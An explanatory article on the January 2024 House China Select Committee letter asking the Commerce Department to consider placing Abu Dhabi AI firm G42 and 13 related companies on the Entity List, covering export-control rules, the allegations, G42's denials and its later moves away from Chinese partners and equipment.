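# The January 2024 House China Select Committee letter asking the Commerce Department to review G42

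## G42, US export controls and the concerns of 2023

In a letter on January 3, 2024, Mike Gallagher, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to investigate Group 42 Holding (G42), an artificial intelligence company in Abu Dhabi. He also asked her to examine whether G42 and 13 related companies belonged on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. According to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), Commerce Department rules have instead let G42 receive advanced AI chips without a license since July 2026, but the company stands to lose this approval in April 2027 if it has not become a US company by then.

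### The company and its partners

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed founded G42 in 2018, The Wire China reported. He is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. He is also G42's chairman and controlling shareholder, according to *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* (Gordon, 2023). Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, have invested undisclosed amounts in the company.

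Much of what the public knew about the company by the end of 2023 came from one New York Times article, Mazzetti and Wong's *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China* (2023). According to the article, Tahnoon was also deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, headed an $853 billion sovereign wealth fund and oversaw the country's most valuable listed firm. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a digital watchdog group at the University of Toronto, told the Times that Tahnoon's companies were "master classes in blending state power and business." That blend is a large part of why Washington took an interest, since G42's promises and the risks it posed were close to being those of the Emirati state.

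G42 had an Arabic-language AI model, a health care company, a genome-sequencing program and a $10 billion technology fund, 42XFund. Its subsidiary Presight AI sold surveillance technology to police forces around the world, including software that Mazzetti and Wong described as nearly identical to products popular with Chinese police.

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, earned degrees from Hawaii Pacific University and George Washington University in the 1990s. His LinkedIn page lists him as a chief technology officer at MicroStrategy, a technology company in Virginia, from 1999 to 2014. He then moved to the UAE and later gave up his US citizenship for Emirati citizenship. One of his earlier ventures there, Pegasus, belonged to DarkMatter, an Emirati cyber-intelligence and hacking firm. In 2017, Pegasus signed an agreement with the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei to develop surveillance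 technology for police. (The Israeli spyware of the same name is unrelated.) Xiao also ran a firm called Pax AI. According to a 2019 US intelligence assessment, Pax AI stored the data from ToTok, a messaging app that American agencies had identified as a spying tool of the Emirati government. Company representatives denied that ToTok was built for spying.

By 2023 G42 had both American and Chinese partners. It had agreements with Microsoft and Dell, and in October it announced a partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It had also signed a $100 million supercomputer deal with Cerebras, a California chipmaker that held contracts with the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Energy.

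G42 had worked with or invested in several Chinese companies. Huawei, which was under US sanctions, had helped build its computing infrastructure. In 2020 G42 distributed Covid-19 tests from the genetics company BGI and ran late-stage vaccine trials with the state drugmaker Sinopharm. In early 2023 it bought about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, according to a Bloomberg report that Mazzetti and Wong cited.

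G42 did not dispute that it had used Chinese equipment. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior executive, told the Times that the company had begun talks with Microsoft in late 2022 about replacing its infrastructure. He said G42 had turned to American suppliers, including Cerebras and Nvidia, in 2023 to move away from a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware." He added that G42's operations complied fully with US rules. The company did not answer the paper's questions about particular Chinese partners.

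### The warnings of 2023

On November 27, 2023, the Times made public a months-long US campaign to pressure G42. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had raised G42 with Tahnoon when he visited the White House in June. American officials believed that the company was hiding the extent of its work with China. In that meeting and others, according to a dozen people familiar with the discussions, the Biden administration voiced concern about G42's leadership, pressed the company to cut its ties with Chinese companies and agencies, and raised the possibility of sanctions.

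CIA director William Burns and Raimondo both raised the matter with the Emiratis on trips to Abu Dhabi that year. So when Gallagher wrote to Raimondo in January, she had been negotiating over G42 for some time and had access to intelligence on the company that the public did not.

The officials had two main fears. One was that advanced American technology could reach Chinese companies or the Chinese government through G42. The other, described by two officials familiar with the intelligence reports, was that the company's dealings with Chinese firms might give Beijing the genetic data of millions of Americans and others. The second fear had a precedent in 2020, when the Emirati government donated tens of thousands of the BGI tests to Nevada and American officials warned the state against using them, as the Associated Press reported at the time. The CIA had also written a classified profile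 of Xiao, but Mazzetti and Wong could not establish its conclusions.

The commercial ties are the best documented of these claims, since many of them were public and G42 acknowledged the Chinese hardware. Sources, most of them unnamed, described the June warning, the threat of sanctions, the CIA profile and the two fears. Officials who were negotiating may also have had reasons to want the pressure known. Kathleen Waters of the National Security Council, the one administration official quoted by name on the subject, declined to discuss G42 specifically. She spoke of "strong concerns" about China acquiring sensitive American technology and data, and said the administration welcomed "progress to date." Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, said no American official had ever raised the matter with his company.

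Both fears were also about what G42 could do. The officials did not say that it had passed any specific chip or dataset to China.

Later reporting supports the part about the CIA. In July 2026 The Jerusalem Post summarized a Wall Street Journal account of a veteran officer the CIA sent to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess G42. Working under diplomatic cover, he looked into the company's leadership, partnerships and security practices, and into Xiao in particular.

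Xiao himself responded to the Times article two days later, on stage at a Fortune conference in Abu Dhabi. He said that he had not finished reading it, but that G42 kept its partners' data safe and was accountable for any data that American counterparts shared. According to Gordon's report, he also said that the difficulty came once data or models reached a customer, "where you don't have that type of control anymore." That is fairly close to export officials' worry about diversion, in which controlled technology passes from an approved buyer to someone who is not allowed to have it.

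### How the Entity List works

Five weeks after the article, Gallagher proposed using the Entity List, which names foreign parties to which exporters generally cannot send US-controlled goods, software or technology without a license. The list is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and is maintained by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use goods.

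The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* sets out the legal test. The government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that a party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The section's examples include supporting terrorism, obstructing a BIS inspection and conduct that poses a risk of violating the EAR.

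This standard is not hard to meet, since a company need not have broken any law and the risk may even arise from circumstances outside its control. BIS said it listed subsidiaries of BGI in March 2023 because their genetic work "poses a significant risk of contributing to monitoring and surveillance" by the Chinese government. Fears like those in the Times article could therefore have supported listing G42 if the government had specific facts behind them. But the section rules out listing a "U.S. person," which may matter if G42 meets the 2026 condition and becomes an American company.

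An interagency body, the End-User Review Committee, makes the decision. Commerce chairs it, and State, Defense and Energy sit on it, with Treasury joining where appropriate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure:

- Any member agency may propose a name.
- The committee votes within 30 days of the proposal's circulation, unless all members agree to wait.
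- A majority is enough to add a company.
- An agency that dislikes the result can appeal to two higher interagency boards and finally to the President.

Once a company is on the list, exporters need a license for every item that its entry covers, whether the company is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. The requirement also applies to reexports and transfers within a country. An entry can cover anything "subject to the EAR," which includes ordinary American goods as well as sensitive ones. License exceptions, which let exporters skip the application in many routine cases, are generally unavailable. The entry also states how BIS will judge applications, for instance case by case or with a presumption of denial. A listing does not freeze a company's assets, and it would not in itself have stopped an American firm from investing in G42.

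It is harder to remove a company from the Entity List than to add one. A company requests removal by writing to the chair of the End-User Review Committee with its reasons. BIS may remove the company if it has stopped the activities in question and is unlikely to resume them, or if it no longer poses a significant risk. The committee's members must agree unanimously, so a single agency can block removal at that stage, though the others can then take the case to higher boards. The company has no further administrative appeal.

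In January 2024, listing a company did not automatically restrict its subsidiaries, which probably explains why Gallagher individually named 13 companies related to G42. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule in September 2025 to extend the restrictions to affiliates, but soon suspended it. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension to January 10, 2027.

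### What a listing would have added

G42 could not freely buy the best American AI chips even without a listing. Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia's sales of AI chips to some countries* reported in August 2023 that the government had told Nvidia during the spring and summer that it needed licenses to sell some of its A100 and H100 chips to certain customers, including some in the Middle East. The government followed this with a general rule in October.

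The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from November 17, 2023, extended a license requirement for advanced chips, which had covered only China and Macau, to dozens of other countries. BIS cited the risk of diversion to China. The rule identifies those countries using the Export Administration Regulations' Country Groups, which classify countries by the kind of concern they raise. The UAE was then in group D:4, for concerns about missile technology, and in neither of the two favored groups whose members were exempt from the new requirement, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* noted.

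Under the rule, however, BIS would presume approval for sales to the UAE unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, in which case it would presume denial. G42 had its headquarters in Abu Dhabi, so the presumption of approval applied despite its Chinese business partners.

For example, an American supplier might have wanted to sell G42 two servers in January 2024. One is built around Nvidia's H100, a chip for training and running large AI models, and the other is an ordinary office server containing nothing that needs a license for the UAE. A strict listing of G42 would have covered all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial.

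| Sale to G42 in Abu Dhabi | G42 not listed | G42 listed in strict form |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 server | Seller needs a license; BIS presumes approval | Seller needs a license; BIS presumes denial |
| Ordinary office server | Seller needs no license | Seller needs a license; BIS presumes denial |

The license application for the H100 server would have looked much the same, but approval would have been likely instead of denial. Nvidia (2023) confirmed in a securities filing that the October rule covered sales to the UAE of the H100 and any system containing one. It also warned investors that it had "no assurance" of getting licenses, or of getting them promptly, so the presumption of approval did not guarantee a license.

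A strict listing would have covered the everyday equipment, such as office servers, and the spare parts and software that a technology company buys from American suppliers, none of which the chip rule touched. It would also have applied to G42 wherever it operated, whereas the October rule depended mainly on where the chips were going and so would not have covered a G42 data center in, say, France. An entry limited to certain items, or one with case-by-case review, would have done less. BIS could also have acted without a public listing, since section 744.11 allows it to notify individual exporters that sales to a particular party need a license.

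The Select Committee could not take any of these steps itself. The House created the committee to study strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and House Resolution 11 authorizes it to investigate and submit policy recommendations. It cannot grant or refuse a license, and it cannot vote or propose names on the End-User Review Committee. Gallagher could ask Raimondo to act and press her for an explanation if she did not. Even if she agreed, Commerce would have needed at least two other departments to vote with it.

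## What the letter asked for, what it alleged and how G42 replied

The committee released Gallagher's letter, dated January 3, 2024, on January 9, according to AFP's *US lawmaker calls for probe of UAE tech firm over China ties* (2024). The letterhead of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party lists members of both parties, but only Gallagher signed the letter, as chairman.

Gallagher worded the request cautiously. He asked Commerce to investigate "possible export control risks" and to "closely examine whether" G42 and the 13 related companies warranted listing. Some press reports overstated this. Cabral (2024), in *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses 'unfounded and irresponsible' report on alleged China ties*, wrote that Gallagher had urged Washington to add the companies to the list. Still, he fairly clearly wanted them listed. He asked Commerce for a "detailed explanation" by February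 2 if it decided that any of the companies did not belong on the list, but not if it decided to list them.

Much of Gallagher's evidence was already public. The letter's six footnotes cite five news articles, including the November 2023 Times article, and one think-tank study, and he credited The Wire China in the text. Two passages rely on "documents reviewed by the Committee," which he neither quoted nor identified. Elsewhere he inferred a risk from ties between companies or people.

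### The 13 companies

Ten of the 13 companies were in mainland China or Hong Kong. Most of the connections in the table come from The Wire China, which had searched corporate records and company announcements for a November 2023 article.

| Group | Companies on Gallagher's list | Connection to G42 |
|---|---|---|
| G42 businesses in the Emirates | Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence; Presight AI; Hayat BioTech | G42's arms for AI research, surveillance and data analysis, and health care |
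| G42 subsidiaries in China | G42 Shanghai Investment; Beijing Qingzi Future Network Technology | G42's chief investment officer ran both |
| Pegasus in China | Pegasus Technology (Beijing) | Xiao was its executive director |
| Chinese business partners | Guangzhou HeyGears Technology; Beijing Yeecall Interactive Network Technology | G42 invested in HeyGears, with Xiao as vice chairman; Yeecall supplied technology for the ToTok app |
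| DarkMatter in China | Five companies, in Guangzhou, Hong Kong, Beijing, Shenzhen and Chengdu | Gallagher called DarkMatter a "corporate affiliate" of G42 |

Gallagher named Presight AI, Hayat BioTech, HeyGears, Yeecall and the two G42 subsidiaries in China only in the letter's list of companies, and made no specific allegation against any of them. He also did not describe what the five DarkMatter companies do.

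The Wire China's article would have given him some material. For instance, the chief investment officer, Zhang Xiaoping, was previously chief operating officer of Yitu, a Chinese AI firm the US government sanctioned in 2019 for allegedly aiding the repression of the Uyghurs. But all the article reports about HeyGears, a 3D-printing company that also operates in California, is G42's investment and Xiao's post.

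### Peng Xiao, Pegasus and DarkMatter

The letter's most serious charge is about Xiao. Citing the committee's documents, Gallagher wrote that Xiao "operates and is affiliated with" an expansive network of Emirati and Chinese companies. He wrote that these companies develop dual-use (civilian and military) technologies and "materially support" human rights abuses and military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing on civilian technology for its armed forces. Documents that showed this would largely meet the listing standard, but Gallagher gave no instance of such support. As an example, he cited Xiao's leadership posts at Pegasus, a DarkMatter subsidiary, and his directorship of Pegasus Technology (Beijing).

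Gallagher's source for the Beijing company was The Wire China, which had found Xiao's directorship in corporate data. He left out the outlet's caveat that it was "unclear what the activities of the Chinese subsidiary were."

The case against DarkMatter is better documented. According to a Reuters investigation cited by The Wire China, the company hired former American intelligence officials to develop a system that was later used to target opponents of the Emirati government. Gallagher wrote that the State Department had fined former American employees of DarkMatter for violating the Arms Export Control Act. He then described this as action "against DarkMatter," which overstates it, since fines on former employees are not a penalty on the company. He also complained that BIS had "failed to place any restrictions" on DarkMatter, G42 or their affiliates.

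How much this matters for G42 depends on how closely it is connected to DarkMatter. Gallagher did not explain the companies' ownership. The public evidence is mostly about people who worked for both groups, such as Xiao and Zhou Xiaodong, the chief technology officer of Presight AI, who previously worked at Pegasus. The general manager of Beijing Qingzi was also the supervisor of Pegasus's Chinese subsidiary. When House Republicans raised concerns about G42 again in July 2024, an aide likewise pointed to earlier connections between its staff and DarkMatter, according to Lincoln Daily News' *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal with Emirati AI*. Shared staff can bring know-how and habits from one firm to another, but that does not make G42 responsible for what DarkMatter did.

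### Huawei, BGI and the risk of diversion

Gallagher wrote that G42 "maintains active relationships" with Huawei and BGI. G42's past relationships with both are well established. The Wire China reported that, besides distributing BGI's Covid tests, G42 announced a joint Covid detection laboratory with BGI's genomics company in 2020.

It is harder to tell whether the relationships were still active in January 2024. G42 later said that its dealings with Huawei had ended in 2023. INSS (2024), an Israeli security research institute, wrote in November 2024 that G42 still had connections with BGI, Sinopharm and the Chinese technology company Tencent.

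Gallagher warned that G42 would give BGI "much-needed analytical capacity" to exploit data on American citizens, "to include millions of pregnant women." The headline of the Reuters investigation cited in his footnote, "China's gene giant harvests data from millions of women," does not mention Americans. He also warned that Huawei could weaken US export controls by getting advanced hardware and cloud computing through partners like G42. Cloud computing is a gap in controls on physical goods, because a Chinese company could rent time on chips in Abu Dhabi without importing any. Both warnings were predictions, and Gallagher did not report that either had come true.

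He made a similar argument about Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI. The Washington Times (2024) quoted him as writing that their hardware and software were "at significant risk for diversion to G42's PRC-based affiliates," many of which he accused of supporting Chinese surveillance and human rights abuses. He reasoned that goods could pass through G42 from its American suppliers to its Chinese affiliates. This is plausible, but he did not name a diverted product or give other evidence that it had happened. He did not accuse the three American companies of wrongdoing.

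G42 and Commerce did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment. In November, Microsoft and OpenAI had not responded to The Wire China's questions about G42.

### Petuum, Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI

The next allegation concerned American universities. In June 2023 G42 signed a research partnership with Petuum, an American AI firm that Gallagher connected to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He then followed a series of ties outward from Petuum:

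- Tencent was one of its original investors, and Tencent runs AI and cloud laboratories in China jointly with Huawei.
- Its founder, Eric Xing, held a leadership position alongside Xiao at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi.
- MBZUAI had extensive relationships with Chinese universities that were subject to US export controls on military end users.
- MBZUAI's chairman had written an op-ed in Chinese state media in favor of "international cooperation and knowledge sharing on AI."

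On this basis Gallagher urged BIS to investigate whether G42 and Xiao were using their partnerships and personal connections to "facilitate illicit technology transfer." None of the articles and reports in his footnotes is specifically about Petuum or MBZUAI. The university's ties to Chinese partners are the most relevant, since they could give a military institution access to restricted work. The op-ed is very weak evidence of anything illicit, because university leaders often praise international cooperation. Gallagher did not include Petuum or MBZUAI among the companies he wanted Commerce to consider listing.

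That August, MBZUAI's president, Xing, answered similar claims after the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, published an article about the university. In *Letter to Peter Mattis*, Xing (2024) wrote that the article relied on "innuendo and 'guilt-by-association'" and did not distinguish normal academic contacts from actual channels for improper transfer. He added that he was a US citizen and had disclosed his posts at Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI to both universities and to funding agencies. He also wrote that MBZUAI had bought its chips legally and made its projects public.

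Xing was defending his own institution. In a second article, the Jamestown Foundation reported that MBZUAI had collaborated on research, including on network security, with scientists from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, and from institutions affiliated with it. This goes beyond what Gallagher had offered because it concerns work the university's scientists did, but it still concerns MBZUAI more than G42.

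### Song-Chun Zhu and the press summary

Gallagher's last allegation was about Song-Chun Zhu, an AI scientist who had directed a center at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Zhu left for China in 2020 and set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) there. Gallagher, citing a Newsweek investigation, alleged that Zhu had done dual-use research with Defense Department money while belonging to the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese state program that recruits scientists from abroad.

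He also cited a study of BIGAI by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* supports part of his account. BIGAI has state backing and has recruited about 30 top scientists educated at leading American and British universities, several of whom trained under US government programs. The summary does not mention G42 or DarkMatter.

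For the connection to G42, Gallagher again cited the committee's unpublished documents. He said they showed that Zhu had worked on joint research projects with Inception, G42's research subsidiary, and that Zhu and Xing had known each other for decades and lectured at conferences together. He also called Zhu one of DarkMatter's "lead AI research collaborators," but cited no source.

Gallagher wanted BIS to make sure that "no further" dual-use research or controlled technology reached G42 through BIGAI. "No further" implies that some already had, but he described no such transfer. The request is also odd because it concerns technology passing from Beijing to Abu Dhabi, whereas elsewhere in the letter he feared that technology would pass from Abu Dhabi to China.

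The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made stronger claims in its press summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), than Gallagher did in the letter. The committee wrote that a Chinese scientist "stole millions of dollars of American military-funded research from UCLA" to create a government laboratory in Beijing. It did not name him, but the description can only be of Zhu. It added that he could also steal American technology for G42, and that Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI were exposed to "CCP directed IP theft." Gallagher did not accuse anyone of theft in the letter. The committee also presented these points as what its investigation had "found," while much of the letter is about risks that Gallagher wanted Commerce to look into.

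A week later the committee itself used milder language. On January 17 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee announced an inquiry into federal grants to Zhu's projects. Citing Newsweek, the Select Committee wrote that the government had awarded at least $30 million to projects he led, including $1.2 million from the Office of Naval Research in 2021, after he had moved to China. The chairs asked UCLA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Defense Department for documents. Their announcement criticizes the agencies for funding Zhu but does not accuse him of stealing.

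*Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist* (McKenzie, 2024) reported that the NSF had told Newsweek it learned of the risks in Zhu's foreign affiliations only "near the end range" of his funding. The Defense Department had noted that many researchers worked on the grants in question. UCLA did not respond to The Washington Times. Neither McKenzie nor the newspaper reported a comment from Zhu.

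### G42's denial

AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024) confirms that G42 published its reply on January 11. In its *Statement on the New York Times article and the letter*, G42 "categorically" denied the allegations about its "supposed connections to the Chinese government and their military industrial complex."

G42 wrote that its worldwide network included "some Chinese companies" and that such partnerships were "standard practice among global technology companies." It also claimed that since 2022 its strategy had been not to engage with Chinese companies in advanced technologies. It said that it complied with all applicable laws and that any suggestion otherwise was "unfounded and irresponsible."

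The four-paragraph statement does not mention Huawei, BGI, DarkMatter, Zhu or any of the 13 companies. It mentions Xiao only as the source of an earlier interview. When The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, asked for more, G42 said it was "unable to comment further," Cabral reported.

Chinese state media also objected to the letter. The Global Times quoted Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, who accused Washington of trying to create a "chilling effect" on companies that cooperate with China.

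G42 and Gallagher therefore agreed on much of the factual background but disagreed about whether a contract with a Chinese company was a sign of a connection to the Chinese state. G42 considered such contracts ordinary business. Gallagher said the following month that "there is no such thing as a private company in China," according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

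The listing standard falls between these positions, since an association can count if specific facts show why it is dangerous. By that measure, the Huawei tie was probably Gallagher's strongest, because Huawei helped build G42's computing infrastructure. The BGI tie had a precedent, since the bureau had already listed BGI units. Zhu's acquaintance with Xing and Tencent's stake in Petuum would have added little. The claim most clearly about conduct was that Xiao's network materially supported Chinese military programs, but only people who had seen the committee's documents could judge it.

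### The missile report of October 2025

A more specific allegation about Huawei became public almost two years later. On October 25, 2025, the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had received information in 2022 that G42 had given Huawei technology that China then used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. US officials believed the longer range would give Chinese pilots more time to target American fighters in a war over Taiwan, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*.

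*Big Expose* (2025), an India.com summary of the newspaper's report, says that six unnamed people familiar with the matter described the intelligence to the newspaper. Two of them said that the technology had gone to Huawei and had improved the two missiles. Two sources also said that the technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight. Such software can be dual-use, so a company could conceivably have supplied it for a civilian purpose.

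The intelligence alarmed many American officials, but some were more cautious, and they debated whether G42 knew the technology would help the PLA. Middle East Eye added that the UAE may not have broken any laws. The FDD's brief *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) called G42's involvement "unconfirmed," even though the Washington think tank wanted the US to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE.

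G42 rejected the report as "false and defamatory allegations" from "sources with questionable motive and intent." It said its relationship with Huawei had covered only cloud services and ended in 2023, according to EnterpriseAM's *THIS MORNING* (2025). Huawei said there had been "no technology provision or transfer" that could have served military purposes. Neither Middle East Eye nor EnterpriseAM reported a separate reply from the UAE government.

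If the intelligence was right, it describes what Gallagher's letter lacked, a particular transfer to a particular company with a military result. The Bureau of Industry and Security does list companies on such grounds. In January 2025 its *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) announced the listing of ten Chinese entities for advancing China's military modernization. Officials disagreed about what G42 knew, which would presumably have affected any decision about the company.

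The report is weaker support for Gallagher's warning about Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI. The published summaries do not identify the software as American, so the alleged transfer would show that G42 had helped a Chinese company in a way that had military consequences, but not that it had diverted US technology.

The government had this intelligence more than a year before Gallagher wrote. He did not mention it, and it is unclear whether he knew of it. Raimondo appears to have taken the general danger seriously. She told senior Emirati officials it was "one strike and you're out," according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech that Pakistan used* (2025).

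## What G42 promised about China and what it did

Between the summer of 2023 and early 2024, G42 promised to replace its Chinese equipment, give up its Chinese investments and end its presence in China. It made the first of these promises privately to the US government, months before Gallagher wrote his letter.

### The private understanding of 2023

G42 held talks with BIS in 2023 and agreed to reduce its presence in China or face possible penalties, according to people familiar with the discussions. Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* made the agreement public in April 2024, just as Microsoft announced its investment in G42.

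Bartenstein, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) reported that BIS led the American side of the negotiations with the National Security Council's approval. In the summer of 2023, US officials told Emirati executives they would have to choose between the US and China. Xiao and Tahnoon took part in the negotiations, as did Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, and Marty Edelman, G42's general counsel. One person said that G42 was assured of continued access to American AI technology, including Nvidia chips, in exchange for leaving China. BIS declined to comment.

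A G42 spokesman denied that US officials had threatened sanctions during the talks, and said the company wanted to work with the most sophisticated AI firms, which were in the US and sometimes Europe. Placement on the Entity List may never have been very likely, since the State Department and others had warned that it would be catastrophic for relations with the UAE. But BIS could put pressure on G42 without a listing, because it could already refuse licenses for some sales of Nvidia chips to the Middle East.

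In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal published a fuller account, which the Belarusian news site Nasha Niva summarized in *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American*. According to this summary, the approach began in the spring of 2023, when Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, told Tahnoon in Abu Dhabi that the Emirates had to choose. When Tahnoon came to the US in June, American officials gave him a list of demands, including an independent audit to confirm that G42 had broken with its Chinese partners, and he agreed. If that is right, Tahnoon had accepted the main American demands about six months before Gallagher's letter.

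### The public promises

Xiao made the first public promise in December 2023, telling the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides" (Confino, 2023). He mainly meant that G42 would phase out its purchases of servers and other data-center hardware from Huawei, but it was also winding down its dealings with other Chinese partners that might pose security risks. Xiao also gave a commercial reason, saying that Chinese companies were "not leaders in this domain." Ending purchases is a smaller step than removing machines already in use, which G42 later said it was also doing.

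In February 2024, 42XFund told the Financial Times that it had "divested from all its investments in China," according to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Its best-known holding had been a stake of about $100 million in ByteDance, which it bought from existing investors at a price that valued the company at $220 billion, as Free Malaysia Today's *UAE's AI firm buys into ByteDance at US$220bil value* (2023) reported.

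Gallagher responded on February 10 in a statement quoted by Export Compliance Daily. "I'm glad to see G42 reduce its investment exposure to Chinese companies," he said. He argued that any investment in China helped fund the Communist Party's military build-up and surveillance. In the quoted statement, he did not mention Huawei equipment or withdraw his request to Commerce.

Two days later, on February 12, Xiao told Bloomberg that all of G42's earlier Chinese investments were "already divested" and that the company therefore had "no need anymore for any physical China presence." He did not announce that the offices had closed, and Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024) described a company that was still cutting back. The article gave no closing date and did not mention the two Chinese subsidiaries on Gallagher's list. Much of the presence may have been the fund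 itself. According to EnterpriseAM, 42XFund had its headquarters in Shanghai, where a former JD.com executive ran the office.

These dates are hard to reconcile with G42's claim, in its January denial, that it had avoided Chinese companies in advanced technologies since 2022. It launched the Shanghai-based fund that year. News of the ByteDance purchase came out in March 2023. That same month, G42 partnered with BGI again, on the Emirati Genome Program, according to Clemmensen, Redlich and Rumley of the Washington Institute. Either G42 did not count investments and genomics as "advanced technologies," or it began avoiding Chinese companies later than it said.

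### Where the Chinese stakes went

On July 8, 2024, Bloomberg reported that Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over management of 42XFund. People familiar with the matter said the fund had stakes in units of Chinese companies including ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com, and that Lunate planned to hire a small team to help manage the fund.

Lunate is a unit of International Holding Company (IHC), the UAE's largest listed conglomerate, which Tahnoon chairs. His private investment firm, Royal Group, owns most of IHC and is also the parent of G42.

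| | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Fund with the Chinese stakes | 42XFund | 42XFund |
| Manager of the fund | A G42 subsidiary | Lunate |
| Company above the manager | G42 | IHC |
| Parent or majority owner of that company | Royal Group | Royal Group |
| Person in control | Tahnoon | Tahnoon |

The transfer left Tahnoon in ultimate control of the assets, but it would give G42's staff less reason to deal with the Chinese companies. If the assets also left G42's books, an American investor in G42 would no longer be buying an indirect share of ByteDance. However, Bloomberg described a change of management, and it is unclear whether Lunate or IHC paid anything for the assets.

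Whether G42 broke its promise depends partly on what "divested" means. Xiao and the fund both used the word, which can cover a transfer to a sister company. Others took it to mean a sale to outsiders. For instance, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) introduced Gallagher's statement as a response to news that G42 had "sold its stake in Chinese companies." Xiao's claim could have been accurate if the transfer to Lunate was already complete in February. The fund's claim is harder to defend, because Bloomberg's sources said 42XFund itself still had Chinese stakes in July.

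Bloomberg wrote that the move raised questions about the "spirit" of the 2023 understanding, but that it was not clear exactly what G42 had promised to do with its Chinese assets. Without knowing the terms, people outside the talks cannot say that the transfer breached them. By Gallagher's reasoning, though, the transfer achieved very little, because he objected to money going into Chinese companies and the same sheikh's business empire still had money in them.

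A G42 spokesman referred Bloomberg's questions to 42XFund. Neither 42XFund nor the UAE government responded, and Lunate and Microsoft declined to comment. Three days after the report, *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024), from the House Select Committee on the CCP, noted a pledge to "wind down" G42's investments in China but warned that "the devil is in the details."

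G42 later gave a different account of the sale. A senior representative told CSIS researchers, who visited the UAE in late 2024, that the company had "willingly" divested its passive stakes in ByteDance, the server maker xFusion and the phone maker Honor in November 2023. But their paper said the transfer to Lunate suggested "more of a reorganization than true divestment." It also noted that Lunate offered an exchange-traded fund with large holdings in Alibaba and other Chinese technology companies, but that fund is a separate product and does not help to trace 42XFund's stakes.

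In 2026, Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report on the Trump family's business with the UAE, went further. It said reporting suggested G42 had tried to "obfuscate its ties to Beijing." Its source was Bloomberg's July 2024 article. The report also says that MGX, another investment firm under Tahnoon, acquired 15 percent of TikTok in January 2026. MGX got that stake when TikTok's US business was separated from ByteDance, and the deal has no evident connection to 42XFund's shares. The current ownership of those shares does not seem to be public.

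### How far outsiders could check the equipment

The Huawei equipment mattered more than the shares to Americans worried about chips, because a small stake in ByteDance does not give anyone access to a data center. Outsiders could also watch the equipment being removed.

G42 was still moving away from Chinese technology in the spring of 2024. Raimondo visited the UAE in March, partly to discuss the company's progress, and in April a G42 spokesman said it was leaving Chinese equipment and services behind "in a verifiable way," according to Bartenstein and colleagues.

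The CSIS study contains the most direct published testimony. Microsoft officials told the researchers that Microsoft staff had visited G42 facilities and seen workers strip out and discard Huawei equipment. A G42 representative said the company had scrapped $1.7–2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, though another admitted that much of it had already lost considerable value. These are eyewitness accounts, but they come from interested parties, since Microsoft had invested in G42 and wanted US permission to send chips to the UAE. The UAE embassy had also helped arrange some of the researchers' meetings. The researchers toured one data center, so they could not have checked what remained at G42's other sites.

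They also found it suspicious that China had not publicly complained, since it had retaliated when other countries removed Chinese hardware. They thought China and the UAE might have quietly reached an agreement. China's silence is weak evidence of one, since Beijing could have had other reasons to avoid a dispute with a major trading partner.

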